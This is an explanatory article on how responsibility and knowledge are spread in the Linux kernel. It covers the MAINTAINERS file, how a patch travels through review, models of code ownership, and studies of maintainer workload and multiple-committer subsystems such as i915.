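# Who understands a large program: maintainers, code ownership and knowledge concentration in Linux and other big projects

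## What it means to own, maintain and understand part of a program

Code ownership is the assignment of parts of a program to the people responsible for them. A small program hardly needs it, because whoever wrote it can usually explain all of it. Many people write, check and repair a large program, and most of them know only the part they work on. The Linux kernel is an extreme case, and it is convenient to study because its developers work in public, so anyone can read the code, the arguments over it and the record of who changed what. A kernel is the core of an operating system and shares out the processor, memory and attached devices among the other programs on a machine. Linus Torvalds began writing Linux in 1991 and still makes the final decision on what goes into it. But according to *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the project long ago grew too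 large for any one developer to inspect and select every change unaided.

### How a change gets into the program

A code repository holds a program's files and the history of every change to them. Most Linux developers use a tool called git to manage theirs, and each can keep a full copy. Someone who wants to change the kernel edits their own copy and sends out a *patch*, a text that lists the lines to remove and add, with an explanation. Other developers then *review* the patch by reading it, pointing out faults and asking for a better version. If the people in charge accept it, the patch becomes a *commit*, a lasting entry in the project's history with the author's name and a date.

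The kernel's developers divide the code into *subsystems* such as networking, memory management and video devices. Most subsystems have a *maintainer*, who has overall responsibility for the code, reviews incoming patches and decides which to accept. A patch for a network driver (the code that operates one kind of network device) goes by e-mail to the networking developers' mailing list. If it passes their review, the maintainer adds it to the subsystem's own copy of the kernel source. It also goes into linux-next, a trial combination of all the changes waiting for the next release. Only Torvalds can put it into the mainline, the official version of the kernel. The process may be quick for a small fix but can take years for a large or controversial change.

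A new version of the Linux kernel comes out every two or three months. Torvalds accepts new features for about two weeks, a period called the *merge window*. After that he accepts little except fixes, and publishes a test version, or release candidate, about once a week until the kernel seems stable enough. Linux 7.3 followed this pattern. OSTechNix (2026) reported that the first release candidate came out on 30 August 2026, at the end of a two-week merge window. The final version followed on 18 October, nine weeks after the merge window opened.

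### The size of Linux in 2026

Linux 7.3 has 41,019,555 lines, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. About 31.0 million are code, 4.9 million are comments and 5.1 million are blank. By 1 November, near the end of the merge window for the next version, the total was 41.6 million.

These figures depend on the counting tool. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four tools on the same test version of Linux 7.2 and got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million lines. The lowest came from cloc, which Phoronix also uses. By default, cloc skips about 2.1 million lines of Device Tree files, which describe hardware, because it does not recognise the format. The highest came from counting every line in every file, including images and certificates.

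Line counts also exaggerate how much there is to understand. Leemhuis pointed out in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that drivers make up more than half of the code. sk measured the driver for AMD's graphics chips at about 6.35 million lines, a good part of which are program-generated lists of register definitions that hardly anyone reads. C header files, which mostly hold definitions, give a rough idea of how much of the whole kernel is like this. One of sk's tools found that they account for a quarter of all lines but only about 2.5 per cent of the cyclomatic complexity, a measure that goes up with every branch in the code.

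That still leaves 19.6 million lines of C code outside the headers. Somebody who read 500 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need almost twenty years to read them. They would also fall behind. Leemhuis put the kernel's average growth at 400,000 lines per release, which would take 800 hours to read at the same speed, and a nine-week release cycle has only 360 working hours.

The number of contributors has grown too. Linux 7.3 took in 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, 807 of whom had never contributed before, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*. All three figures are records. They exclude merge commits, which only join two lines of work; the total with merges is 20,260, according to Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History*. Eight months earlier, for Linux 6.19, Corbet's *Development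 statistics for 6.19* (2026) counted 14,344 commits from 2,141 developers, 333 of them new. Newcomers thus rose from 16 to 27 per cent of the contributors to a release.

A person can send a correct one-line fix, with or without an AI tool, and know next to nothing about the file around it, so the records do not imply a matching rise in the number of people who know the kernel. Some of the surge comes from AI tools. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the networking subsystem, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches his subsystem had merged for its next release looked like low-priority, AI-driven fixes and clean-ups, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*. The merge window for Linux 7.4 was larger again, at 19,671 commits. Torvalds put most of that down to AI, though he thought some developers might also have hurried because they expect 7.4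 to receive long-term support, as Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* reports.

### What "owning" a file can mean

Programmers use the word *ownership* for several different things. A contributor to the *Code Ownership* page on WikiWikiWeb, the first wiki, recalled a meeting at which two engineers both pushed for code ownership. One wanted a single person to coordinate all changes, and the other wanted "complete artistic control". Both meanings concern who makes decisions about the code. Ownership can also mean having written the code, or knowing it well enough to explain it or change it safely.

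The person who maintains a file, the person who wrote it and the person who understands it best may be three different people. Suppose that fan.c controls the cooling fan in one make of laptop. Petra is listed as its maintainer in the MAINTAINERS file, which records who is responsible for each part of the kernel. She inherited fan.c with forty other files when a colleague retired, and she has never changed a line of it. Daniel wrote nearly all of it nine years ago, but he now works on databases and no longer remembers why the fan waits three seconds before it slows down. Joon has never sent a patch and is not listed as a maintainer, but he has read every patch to the file for six years because his employer sells the laptops. He answers on the mailing list and catches mistakes. He knows that one model has a slow temperature sensor, and that without the delay its fan would keep switching on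 and off.

Now somebody proposes to delete the delay as a useless leftover. Petra has the authority to accept or refuse the patch, but she doesn't know from experience which would be right. Daniel could probably work it out by rereading his old code, if anyone could reach him. Joon can answer at once. A stranger looking for help would find Petra's name in the MAINTAINERS file and Daniel's in the commit history, but would find Joon's only by reading years of e-mail or asking the right person.

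Petra has *declared ownership*, meaning the project has recorded that she is responsible for the file. Daniel has *authorship*, which anyone can infer from the record of who created and changed the file. Joon has knowledge of the file, which leaves the least evidence of the three.

All of these people are realistic examples. A kernel maintainer's job is to judge other people's patches, so it does not require having written the code. Some authors do stop looking after their code, and the Linux kernel documentation includes a warning that developers who forget about their code after it is merged make a poor impression, and a plea that they keep taking responsibility for it. The networking developers also track reviewing. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, publishes a "review score", roughly the number of patches a person has reviewed minus the number they have posted. Joon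 would have a high review score but would not appear in a table of commits.

Unlike the other two, knowledge also comes in degrees. A developer is either on the list or not, but may be able to explain what fan.c does without knowing which other files rely on it, and a safe change may need both kinds of knowledge. Even Joon might be wrong about a laptop his employer doesn't sell.

### Strong, weak and collective ownership

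Teams also differ in how much control ownership gives the owner. *Code Ownership* (2006), by the software writer Martin Fowler, sorts the schemes he had come across into strong, weak and collective ownership. Under strong ownership, each module (a self-contained piece of the program, such as a class or a file) belongs to one developer, and nobody else may change it. Others have to ask the owner, and can speed things up by sending a patch. Under weak ownership, modules still have owners who take responsibility for them, but other developers may make changes. Collective ownership has no individual owners of modules, according to the summary of Fowler's scheme in InfoQ's *Meeting the Challenge of Collective Code Ownership*. If fan.c had strong ownership, Joon would have to go through Petra to change it. With weak ownership he could fix a fault himself while Petra remained responsible for the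 file, and with collective ownership the file would have no individual owner.

James Coplien argued for strong ownership, in which each module has a single owner, because a developer cannot remember enough to keep up with a body of code that constantly changes. WikiWikiWeb's page on code ownership reproduces his argument. AgileConnection's *Balancing Individual versus Collective Code Ownership* lists Feature-Driven Development as one of the few agile methods (approaches built on short cycles and close teamwork) that let only a module's owner change it.

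The usual complaint about rigid code ownership is that people have to wait for the owner. bradapp (2005), a blogger on software practice, had regularly seen it leave people idle. Shore, in *The Crucible of Great Teams*, asks what a team should do when a code owner is on holiday for two weeks and the code needs a change.

Extreme Programming, another agile method, took the opposite approach. According to WikiWikiWeb's *Collective Code Ownership*, its code belongs to the project, and any engineer may change any class as long as the unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) still pass. Shore and Warden (2021), in *Collective Code Ownership*, also make the whole team responsible for all of its code. A page on the OpenUP development process, also titled *Collective Code Ownership*, argues for shared ownership partly on the grounds that developers who may have to change any piece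 of code become familiar with more of it.

Both camps agree that knowledge matters but disagree about where it comes from. If people can only ever keep a small part of a program in mind, it makes sense to give each person a part and keep others from changing it. But if people learn code by changing it, that restriction stops them from learning the rest. The answer may depend on scale. Industrial Logic's *Collective Code Ownership and Conways Law* criticises sharing all code across an entire organisation, arguing that faults then take longer to diagnose and people have too much to keep in mind. It favours having teams own modules, and its example is Twitter, which split a single large application into separate services.

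These writers rely mostly on their own experience as evidence. Fowler (2006), in *Shifting To Code Ownership*, retells a colleague's story of moving a team from collective to weak ownership to rein in a couple of undisciplined programmers, after which the team worked faster. But the colleague also gave some blunt feedback at the same time, and this was only one team, so the story can't show that the change in ownership made the team faster. Shore, who advocates collective ownership, advises developers in the first edition's *Collective Code Ownership* to ask "the local expert" to work with them on unfamiliar code. So even in a team where everyone may change everything, some people know a given part far better than others.

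Linux fits none of the styles exactly. Anyone may write a patch for any file, and a maintainer decides whether it goes in. That resembles strong ownership with the shortcut Fowler describes, except that the part owned is a whole subsystem and other people write much of its code. bradapp prefers a middle way he calls code stewardship, which is perhaps closer to Linux in spirit.

### Who understands what

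If nobody understands all of Linux, who understands which parts, how can anyone find out, and is that enough? These questions have also begun to matter for AI models, whose inner workings no person wrote. In Linux, the first difficulty is that the obvious places to look can be misleading. The list of maintainers can give one person for a file and the commit history another, when only a third person could explain it.

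How much developers need to understand depends on what they need the knowledge for. Linux developers publish releases without waiting for anyone to understand them in full. They track regressions, things that used to work and no longer do, and try to fix them all before each release. According to the kernel documentation, most releases in the 5.x series still went out with a handful of known regressions, because a project of this size has too many variables to be perfect. This standard has been good enough to ship a kernel every nine or ten weeks, but it is much lower than being able to vouch for what the whole program will do. It also assumes that the people who can repair the faults are still around. The worry that they might not be is behind the *truck factor*, the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble.

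## How responsibility is divided in the Linux kernel

The MAINTAINERS file is a plain text file in the top folder of the kernel's source. In mid-March 2026 it was 29,204 lines long (*List of maintainers*, 2026). Each entry has a heading for one part of the kernel, followed by a few lines that begin with a letter and a colon. Developers change the file by sending patches, as they do with the code.

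### Reading an entry

One real counterpart to the imaginary fan.c is the kernel's driver for the temperature sensor and fan in the Acer Aspire One, a small laptop. Its five-line entry in an August 2026 copy of the Linux kernel's *List of maintainers* gives Peter Kaestle's name and address, a mailing list, the status "Maintained", a web page and the driver's only file, acerhdf.c.

Bigger subsystems need longer entries. Performance events is the part of the kernel that counts things such as cache misses, so that programmers can find out why a program is slow. Its entry in the Linux kernel's list uses most of the available lines:

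| Line | Meaning | Performance events |
|---|---|---|
| M | Person to mail patches to | Peter Zijlstra, Ingo Molnar, Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo, Namhyung Kim |
| R | Designated reviewer, who should get a copy | Six people, including Mark Rutland and Jiri Olsa |
| L | Mailing list | One for this subsystem and one for the whole kernel |
| S | Status | Supported |
| W | Web page | The subsystem's wiki |
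| P | Subsystem profile, a document with extra rules for patches | The handbook for the "tip" tree |
| T | Source tree where the maintainers collect changes | Three git trees |
| F | Files covered | Twelve patterns |

In the Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file, the M lines stand for "mail". Strictly, they only show where to send e-mail, although everybody treats the people on them as the maintainers. The kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* separately sets out the duties of people in charge of a driver or a small feature. They must review every patch that touches only their code, however trivial, and make sure that severe faults get fixed. If several people maintain the same code, approval from one of them is enough.

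The same guide recommends the code's author as the natural maintainer, as long as the author has the time and interest to keep working on it. According to the guide, it is a clear warning sign if a candidate wrote none of the code, so Petra, who inherited fan.c without ever changing a line, would have been a doubtful choice. A separate file called CREDITS lists people who only deserve thanks.

The F lines determine which files an entry covers. A pattern such as drivers/net/ covers everything in that folder and its subfolders. An X line excludes files, so an entry with "F: net/" and "X: net/ipv6/" covers everything in net/ except net/ipv6/. An N line matches text anywhere in a file's path, which suits hardware makers whose code is scattered around the kernel. The guide at the top of the file gives the example of a pattern matching every path that contains "tegra", the name of a family of Nvidia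 chips. K lines match keywords in the content of a patch or file. Somebody who looks after printk, the function that kernel code uses to print messages, could add a K line to hear about every patch that mentions printk, whatever file it changes.

The P line exists because some subsystems have their own rules. The Linux kernel documentation's *Subsystem and maintainer tree specific development process notes* for Linux 7.1 include handbooks for networking, systems on a chip, the tip tree and running virtual machines on x86 processors. A developer who knows how to get a patch into one subsystem may still have to learn the rules of another.

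### Supported, orphaned and in between

The S line normally has one of five values:

- *Supported*: an employer or customer pays somebody to look after the code.
- *Maintained*: somebody looks after it.
- *Odd Fixes*: it has a maintainer, who only has time for an occasional patch.
- *Orphan*: it has no current maintainer, and the file invites readers to take it on.
- *Obsolete*: it is old code, and there is generally a better replacement.

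These status values describe whether someone looks after the code and is paid to do so, not how well anyone understands it. Some entries don't follow the definitions. The entry for the AD1889 sound driver has the status "Maintained" but names no maintainer, only a mailing list. Others, such as the one for the AB8500 battery drivers, have a maintainer but no status.

In the most recent count, the blogger Lunduke (2025), in *Number of Orphaned Linux Kernel Modules Doubles in 2 Years*, found 138 entries with the status Orphan in August 2025, up from 75 two years earlier. Roughly 2,496 entries had an active maintainer, so about 5 per cent were orphans. The status line doesn't show whether the number rose because more maintainers left or because developers got better at admitting that nobody named in an old entry still does the work.

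In *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction*, Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2017) counted 1,142 different M lines, which name maintainers, in Linux 4.8 (October 2016). The same release had 1,731 commit authors. Both numbers are slightly too high because anyone who appears under two addresses is counted twice.

The first 75 entries in the August 2026 copy of the MAINTAINERS file give a rough idea of how the work is spread now. Of these, 59 name exactly one person to mail patches to, ten name two or more, and six name nobody. The documentation calls for at least two maintainers for any piece of code, so that people can take holidays and train successors, and it requires maintainers to be human. One of the six entries that name nobody, for a disk controller driver, gives a company's support address instead. Michael Hennerich, an engineer at Analog Devices, is listed as a maintainer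 in 14 of the 75 entries. The file is in alphabetical order and most of his employer's chips have names that begin with AD, so this sample overstates his share of the whole.

An orphaned driver may still be covered by the maintainers of a larger part of the kernel. For example, the driver for Altera's PCI Express controller is an orphan, but its code is in the folder drivers/pci/controller/, whose entry is marked Supported and lists three maintainers. (PCI Express is the standard connection between a processor and devices such as graphics cards and solid-state drives.) Another entry covers everything in drivers/pci/ and names Bjorn Helgaas. A patch to the orphaned driver therefore goes to four maintainers who know PCI in general, but possibly to nobody who knows that particular chip.

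Entries can overlap like this because the file has no fixed definition of a subsystem. All of PCI has a heading, and so does a driver for one chip. In May 2026 Mauro Carvalho Chehab proposed turning the published version of the file into a table that readers can filter by subsystem. Dunlap (2026), another kernel developer, asked whether the software would identify a subsystem just by its heading.

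### The list in 1996

The Linux kernel's *List of maintainers and how to submit kernel changes* began as a list of contacts. The version in Linux 2.0.3, from 1996, has 334 lines and only about forty entries. In a note signed "AC", the author, evidently Alan Cox, explains that the file is new, that he has put in the existing network contacts and that other people should add themselves. Cox gave his own status for general networking as somewhere between Odd Fixes and Maintained, "subject to workloads".

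The 1996 MAINTAINERS file already had the five status values. Its definition of Supported included a note that paid maintenance was "wildly improbable", and only one entry, for a Cyclades communications card, had that status. In the August 2026 copy, 29 of the first 75 entries are Supported. Both copies have an entry for the drivers for network cards based on the 8390 chip. Paul Gortmaker maintained them in 1996, and they are now "Orphan / Obsolete". The last entry in the 1996 file, REST, covered everything else and listed Linus Torvalds, with the status "Buried alive in email".

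The 1996 entries had no F lines (file patterns), so contributors had to guess from the headings whom to write to. In August 2007, Joe Perches proposed adding the patterns, with a script to look them up. According to Corbet (2007), Perches sent the additions as almost 550 separate patches to the same file, which some people disliked. The patterns and the script, get_maintainer.pl, are now the usual way to find a maintainer.

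### The path of one patch

Suppose Ana builds storage boxes around a processor made by Rockchip. Some solid-state drives don't show up when the box starts, and she traces the fault to the kernel's driver for Rockchip's PCI Express controller. To write her fix, she needs to understand the few hundred lines around the fault and how her drives behave. She trusts that the rest of the kernel does what its documentation and function names describe.

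Ana has to base her patch on a specific version of the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* recommends a mainline release or release candidate, although some changes need to start from a subsystem's tree or from linux-next. She then runs get_maintainer.pl on the patch. The script finds the entries in MAINTAINERS that match the files she changed and prints a list of addresses.

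Her file matches at least three entries. The narrowest is for the Rockchip driver and lists Shawn Lin. The entry for PCI controllers lists Lorenzo Pieralisi, Krzysztof Wilczyński and Manivannan Sadhasivam as maintainers and Rob Herring as reviewer, and the entry for all of PCI lists Helgaas. When an F line matches, the script doesn't search the commit history by default, so its output won't include somebody like Daniel, who wrote the code years ago and moved on. When an N line matches, the script also looks up who has signed commits to the file. No setting will find Joon, because he learned the code by reading it. But the script also prints the addresses of mailing lists, and if Joon reads the right one, he will see the patch.

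Review takes place on those lists. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study by Ralf Ramsauer and colleagues, counted more than 200 kernel mailing lists, divided by topic or subsystem. A large change arrives as a series of small patches in one e-mail thread. People who approve reply with a line such as "Reviewed-by" and their name, which the maintainer copies into the commit message. Lin would have to know the Rockchip hardware and the driver. Since he may not own Ana's drives, he would probably have to rely on her report that the fix works on them.

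Most patches are not accepted on the first attempt. In *Will My Patch Make It?*, Jiang, Adams and German matched patches on the mailing lists from 2005 to 2012 with the commits in Torvalds's repository. About 33 per cent had made it into a release, and most of those took three to six months. The researchers could not follow a patch from one e-mail thread to the next. If a developer's first version failed and a corrected one in a new thread succeeded, they would have counted one failure and one success. The share of ideas that succeed is therefore probably higher than a third.

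Jiang and his co-authors also found that experienced developers got their patches accepted more easily and reviewed faster. This may be because maintainers trust them more or because their patches are better, and the study can't separate the two explanations. In memory management, *Learning From Developers* (2026) found no review for 53.2 per cent of the proposals.

If the PCI maintainers are satisfied, one of them commits the patch to the PCI tree. That maintainer has to know how PCI drivers are supposed to work and whether the fix would break another driver, but can rely on Lin's approval for the details of the Rockchip chip. A subsystem may contain a hundred such drivers, according to the documentation.

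The committed version of a patch may differ from the one its author sent. *The List is the Process* (2019), also by Ramsauer and colleagues, gives an example from BusyBox, a collection of small command-line tools. Its maintainer, Denys Vlasenko, received two patches from Tias Guns, changed them heavily, combined them into one commit and rewrote the message. A maintainer may therefore have written part of a commit that carries somebody else's name, so the commit history is an imperfect guide to who knows the code.

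The fix goes from the PCI tree into linux-next, where it is combined with pending changes from other subsystems. Whoever assembles linux-next has to notice when two trees conflict, which takes broad knowledge of how the kernel fits together but no special knowledge of Rockchip. Stephen Rothwell did this job for 18 years. In February 2026 the developers recorded his retirement in the CREDITS file, according to the Linux kernel's *Commit Graph* (2026), and Dunlap sent a patch to correct the maintainer information for linux-next.

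When the merge window opens, Helgaas sends Torvalds a *pull request*, an e-mail asking him to merge everything collected in the PCI tree. One request can carry hundreds of commits. To read all 19,671 commits of the Linux 7.4 merge window in fourteen ten-hour days, Torvalds would have had to read more than two a minute. He can look at a summary, read the parts that worry him and refuse a request he doesn't like. For nearly everything else he relies on his past experience of working with Helgaas.

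Jiang and his co-authors described kernel development as a strict hierarchy under Torvalds, and Ramsauer and colleagues described it as a semi-formal one. The kernel's documentation describes Linux as "an anarchy held together by (rarely expressed) mutual respect, trust and convenience" rather than as something like a company. Hierarchy and anarchy are both partly accurate descriptions. Code moves up through ranks of maintainers, and those at each rank can refuse it. But most of the people involved work for different employers, and Torvalds can't order any of them to review a patch.

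### Whether the file matches what happens

The route a patch takes starts from the MAINTAINERS file, so a wrong entry sends it to the wrong people. For *MAINTAINERS truth and fiction* (2021), Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, searched the history for commits in which a maintainer had written, handled or reviewed a patch to the files their entry covers. Of 2,280 entries, 367 had no maintainer or one who did not appear anywhere in the history. Many of these covered hardware that hardly anyone uses, such as floppy drives on old Arm computers.

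The script made mistakes in both directions. Chehab objected that it had marked an active maintainer of a Renesas video driver as inactive because the maintainer signed his work with a slightly different e-mail address. Another developer wrote that it had missed him for a similar reason. Conversely, somebody who made one commit in 2006 and then disappeared would not be among the 367.

In a second, more useful test, Corbet looked for entries whose files had changed in at least 50 commits over the previous year, but whose maintainers were missing or had been inactive for six months. He found 30. Two had file patterns that covered far too much, three gave a company address whose staff were doing the work under their own names, and in eight more, someone else had quietly taken over. The other 17 seemed to have no maintainer. One of these was /proc, the part of the kernel that presents information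 about running programs as files. It had received 171 commits, and almost every Linux system depends on it.

Wolfram Sang was looking after one of the 17, the drivers for I2C controllers (I2C is a simple connection for sensors and other small chips), when he had time, because he maintained the core I2C code and nobody else had offered. The file did not show this, so a newcomer reading the entry would have thought that nobody was looking after these drivers.

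Just over 2,800 files matched no entry. Most were header files that probably had someone responsible for them, but 72 were in kernel/, which holds some of the most central code. Bulwahn (2021), in *Related work to MAINTAINERS truth and fiction*, had looked at files that fall only under THE REST, the modern successor of Torvalds's catch-all entry. He tried to assign the header files to entries by hand and concluded that the work needed scripts, with experts to check the results.

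Other entries cover too much. Corbet is officially responsible for the whole Documentation folder but admits he doesn't maintain many of the files in it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation subsystem maintainer entry profile* describes the subsystem's boundaries as "rather fuzzier than normal". Other maintainers control some parts of it and change other parts when it suits them. According to the profile, one person does the whole job in his own time, although the documentation asks for two maintainers everywhere else.

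In a bachelor's thesis on the kernel's maintenance structure, Pia Eichinger checked whether patches went in through the people responsible for them under MAINTAINERS. Bulwahn quotes her conclusion that, on a strict reading of the file, around 20 per cent of patches were "theoretically wrongly integrated", meaning that they went in through somebody the file did not make responsible. She added that reality is more complicated than the strict reading. She also sorted the kernel into 12 major subsystems, far fewer than the 2,280 entries in MAINTAINERS.

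Later figures look better. A group of researchers who did not give their names on their *Maintainers Survey* website put the share of regularly integrated patches at about 65 per cent in 2011 and 90 per cent in 2022. They describe the analysis as early-stage and suggest that it is relevant to how well the project's processes cope with growth. The rise may equally show that the MAINTAINERS file has improved. If someone who had long been merging patches was given an M line, the same kind of merge would then count as regular instead of irregular.

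The survey asked maintainers about two commits that broke the strict rule. In one, Tetsuo Handa wrote a change to the kernel's lock-checking code and committed it himself in April 2021, two months after sending the last version to the mailing lists. The MAINTAINERS file listed him only for TOMOYO, an unrelated security module. In the other, Jani Nikula, who was responsible for Intel's graphics drivers, committed a patch by Swati Sharma to the general graphics code. Both men were established maintainers, and that standing seems to have let them commit changes outside their own areas, though Handa's change was much further from his area than Nikula's.

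Developers do correct the list, and in Jakub Kicinski's networking subsystem they remove inactive maintainers once a year. In March 2026, Kicinski (2026) used scripts to find inactive maintainers of code with at least 70 commits in two years or 120 in five. He moved them to CREDITS if they had introduced the driver, written at least a third of the existing code, or made a quarter of the commits before they became inactive. He asked readers to report errors, since he had mostly relied on the scripts. These rules separate declared ownership from authorship, so authors still get credit while patches go to people who will answer.

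### Who can stop a change

No program stops a kernel maintainer from committing a patch outside his own area, as Handa's commit shows. The only real barrier is that the people further up can refuse to pull it. In the graphics subsystem this barrier is lower, because many contributors are allowed to commit to a shared tree. *Maintainers Don't Scale* reports that patch authors committed 70 per cent of the patches themselves in the first year of this arrangement. That may be why commits like Nikula's look irregular when checked only against the file.

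Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, lists code owners in files called OWNERS within its folders. The review system normally blocks a change until an owner of every affected file has approved it. An owner of a higher folder can usually approve it too, so work can continue when one owner is away. LLVM, a large collection of tools for building compilers, has a list of maintainers that is more like Linux's MAINTAINERS file. LLVM maintainers are supposed to make sure changes in their area are properly reviewed, but other experienced contributors may approve them, so the code can keep changing if a maintainer stops responding.

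## How the work of reviewing is shared among Linux maintainers

Maintainers can refuse patches, but that right is of little use if they have no time to read them. At the developers' 2015 summit, Torvalds said he had come to like *group maintainership*, in which several people share responsibility for one subsystem, though many developers doubted that it would work. *On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies how much work each maintainer had, whether the load was growing and how much extra maintainers helped.

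### Measuring the load

Nobody records how many hours maintainers work, so Zhou and colleagues counted three things that should take up a maintainer's time: the files they were responsible for, the commits to those files, and the number of people who wrote those commits. They chose these measures after reading the project's records and interviewing four maintainers. For every month from April 2009 to the end of 2016, they used the MAINTAINERS file and get_maintainer.pl, the script that Ana ran on her patch, to find everyone responsible for each file.

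More than three quarters of the files had more than one maintainer, so the researchers divided each file's load equally. In their example, a maintainer shares one file with one colleague and a second file with two. In a given month, one author changes the first file twice, and six authors change the second file once each. The maintainer's share is then:

- 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a file
- 1/2 × 2 + 1/3 × 6 = 3 commits
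- 1/2 × 1 + 1/3 × 6 = 2.5 authors

The division makes a big difference. Without it, the average maintainer of drivers would have looked after 112.8 files rather than 25.4.

The study covered seven of the kernel's top-level folders. Each maintainer counted under the folder in which he or she had the most files. These are the monthly loads that Zhou and colleagues calculated:

| Folder | Files, mean | Files, median | Commits, mean | Commits, median |
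|---|---|---|---|---|
| arch (code for particular processors) | 80.3 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| sound | 47 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| drivers | 25.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| fs (file systems) | 21 | 10 | 5.8 | 1 |
| net (networking) | 20.1 | 7 | 5.9 | 1 |
| kernel (the central code) | 2.8 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| mm (memory management) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The medians are far below the means because a few people do most of the work. The typical sound maintainer had one file and dealt with a commit about every three months, but Jaroslav Kysela and Takashi Iwai were responsible for the whole sound subsystem. In drivers, about 10 per cent of the maintainers did 80 per cent of the work. In most other folders, 20 to 40 per cent of the maintainers did that share. Memory management was the exception, with about 80 per cent of the maintainers doing 80 per cent of the work.

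The load per maintainer did not grow between 2009 and 2016, and in arch and sound it fell, because the number of maintainers rose faster than the number of commits. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence against the fear that maintainers would be overwhelmed, but warned that a few busy maintainers might still face a growing workload.

They counted only commits that reached the mainline, leaving out mailing list discussion and patches that maintainers read and rejected. They defended this by quoting an interviewee who said that rejecting a patch is easier than accepting it, because whoever accepts it may have to look after it for twenty years. The assumption that rejecting patches is easier was fair in 2017, but it is much weaker now that maintainers complain mainly about patches they don't want.

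### Four maintainers for twice the output

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how much more work a group can handle when more maintainers share the same files. They regressed the logarithm of a maintainer's load on the logarithm of the average number of maintainers per file, controlling for the individual and the folder. A slope of 0 would mean that each added maintainer handles as much as someone working alone, while a slope of −1 would mean that the whole group handles no more than one person could.

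The slopes were −0.41 for files, −0.54 for commits and −0.59 for authors. If all three are rounded to −0.5, each of *n* maintainers handles 1/√*n* of what one would handle alone, so together they handle √*n* times as much. Two maintainers handle about 1.4 times as much as one, and four handle twice as much. With the unrounded slopes, four maintainers handle about 2.3 times as many files, 1.9 times as many commits and 1.8 times as many authors.

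The study's measure of output is loose, because it credits each maintainer of a file with an equal share of every commit to that file, whether or not they read it. When a second maintainer is listed for a file, the first one's share halves, even if she works exactly as before. The slope therefore depends partly on how names are spread over the MAINTAINERS file. The study was also observational, and some files may have several maintainers because those files were busy or difficult to begin with.

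So the square-root rule is only indirect evidence about understanding. Petra, who never changed a line of fan.c, would get credit as maintainer for every commit to 41 files, and Joon would get none. Under the August 2026 list, Ana's fix to the Rockchip driver would count as a fifth of a commit for each of five maintainers, although only Shawn Lin could be expected to know the chip. Perhaps extra maintainers add less because each of them has to learn the same code, or because they spend time agreeing with one another. The researchers tested neither explanation. If the first is right, the lost output has some benefit, since a project with four people who know a file can manage without one of them.

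One maintainer interviewed by Zhou and colleagues described memory management as a tiny but very central subsystem, whose developers are much more specialised and experienced than ordinary driver developers. A driver is fairly self-contained, and a newcomer can write one with little help. Zhou and colleagues suggested that few maintainers are capable of looking after the central code. If so, adding names to the list of maintainers won't help much until more people can do that work.

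### Giving authors the right to commit

In *multiple-committer* subsystems, regular contributors can commit patches themselves. The best-known example in Linux is i915, the driver for Intel's graphics chips. Daniel Vetter, who helped introduce this arrangement there, described it in *Maintainers Don't Scale* in 2017, when nineteen people had commit rights. Once their patches had passed review, they could add them to the driver's tree without waiting for a maintainer.

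Vetter complained that almost every tree had a single maintainer, who was often busy with something else. Some maintainers of small areas collected patches only once per release, which added a three-month wait. A simple graphics driver might need preparatory patches in five trees before anyone could merge it, and at any time at least one of the five maintainers would be away.

Vetter's *Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics* examines how often maintainers' own patches are reviewed by others. Git stores both the author of a commit and the person who committed it, and Vetter counted a commit as a maintainer's own when the two were the same. He counted the rest as the work of contributors who needed a maintainer's help. Outside the graphics subsystem, about 75 per cent of maintainers' own patches had no recorded review by anybody else. The figure was about 70 per cent in the central kernel and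 memory-management code and less than 3 per cent for the Intel driver.

A patch without a "Reviewed-by" line may still have been reviewed, since people may have discussed it without leaving a tag. The test also fails in the subsystem that Vetter wanted to hold up as a model, because ordinary contributors there have commit rights, so a commit whose author and committer are the same person need not come from a maintainer.

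He was also arguing for a change that he had helped to make. Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald examined the same driver from outside in *Scaling open source communities* (2020). They looked at the pressure on maintainers, how long patches took to be merged, the complexity of the work and quality assurance. They found that the burden on the i915 maintainers fell significantly after the change, and that the arrangement worked well as more committers joined.

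Tan and colleagues recommended the model only for subsystems whose maintainers are overloaded and which already have trustworthy people to promote. They thought its success also depended on enough testing before each commit, strict review, and tools that simplify the work and prevent mistakes. They used a network analysis to identify possible committers in other subsystems, then e-mailed the maintainers to ask about them.

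The main limit on the model is its need for trustworthy candidates. Commit rights remove the wait for a maintainer, but somebody other than the author still has to understand the patch well enough to review it. A subsystem with only one expert has nobody to share the work with. Vetter's answer was that review itself produces people who understand the code. At first perhaps only the author does, "and that's not a given", but after a good review at least two people should.

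### Who answers the e-mail

For *Learning From Developers*, Chih-En Lin and colleagues at Purdue University collected messages from the memory-management mailing list from 2015 to November 2025. The number of messages per year rose from 17,108 to 49,855 over that period. They also sampled 100 threads at random from each year, and in every year's sample more than half of the patches had received no reply.

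The paper examines 2024 more closely, using a sample of 228 threads, about twenty a month, with 1,633 patches and 3,950 replies. The figure of 53.2 per cent of patches without a review comes from this sample. Maintainers responded to 23.2 per cent of the patches and sent 36.4 per cent of the replies. One maintainer sent 13.7 per cent, but the wording leaves it unclear whether this is a share of all replies, which would be about 540 messages, or only of the maintainers' replies, which would be about 200.

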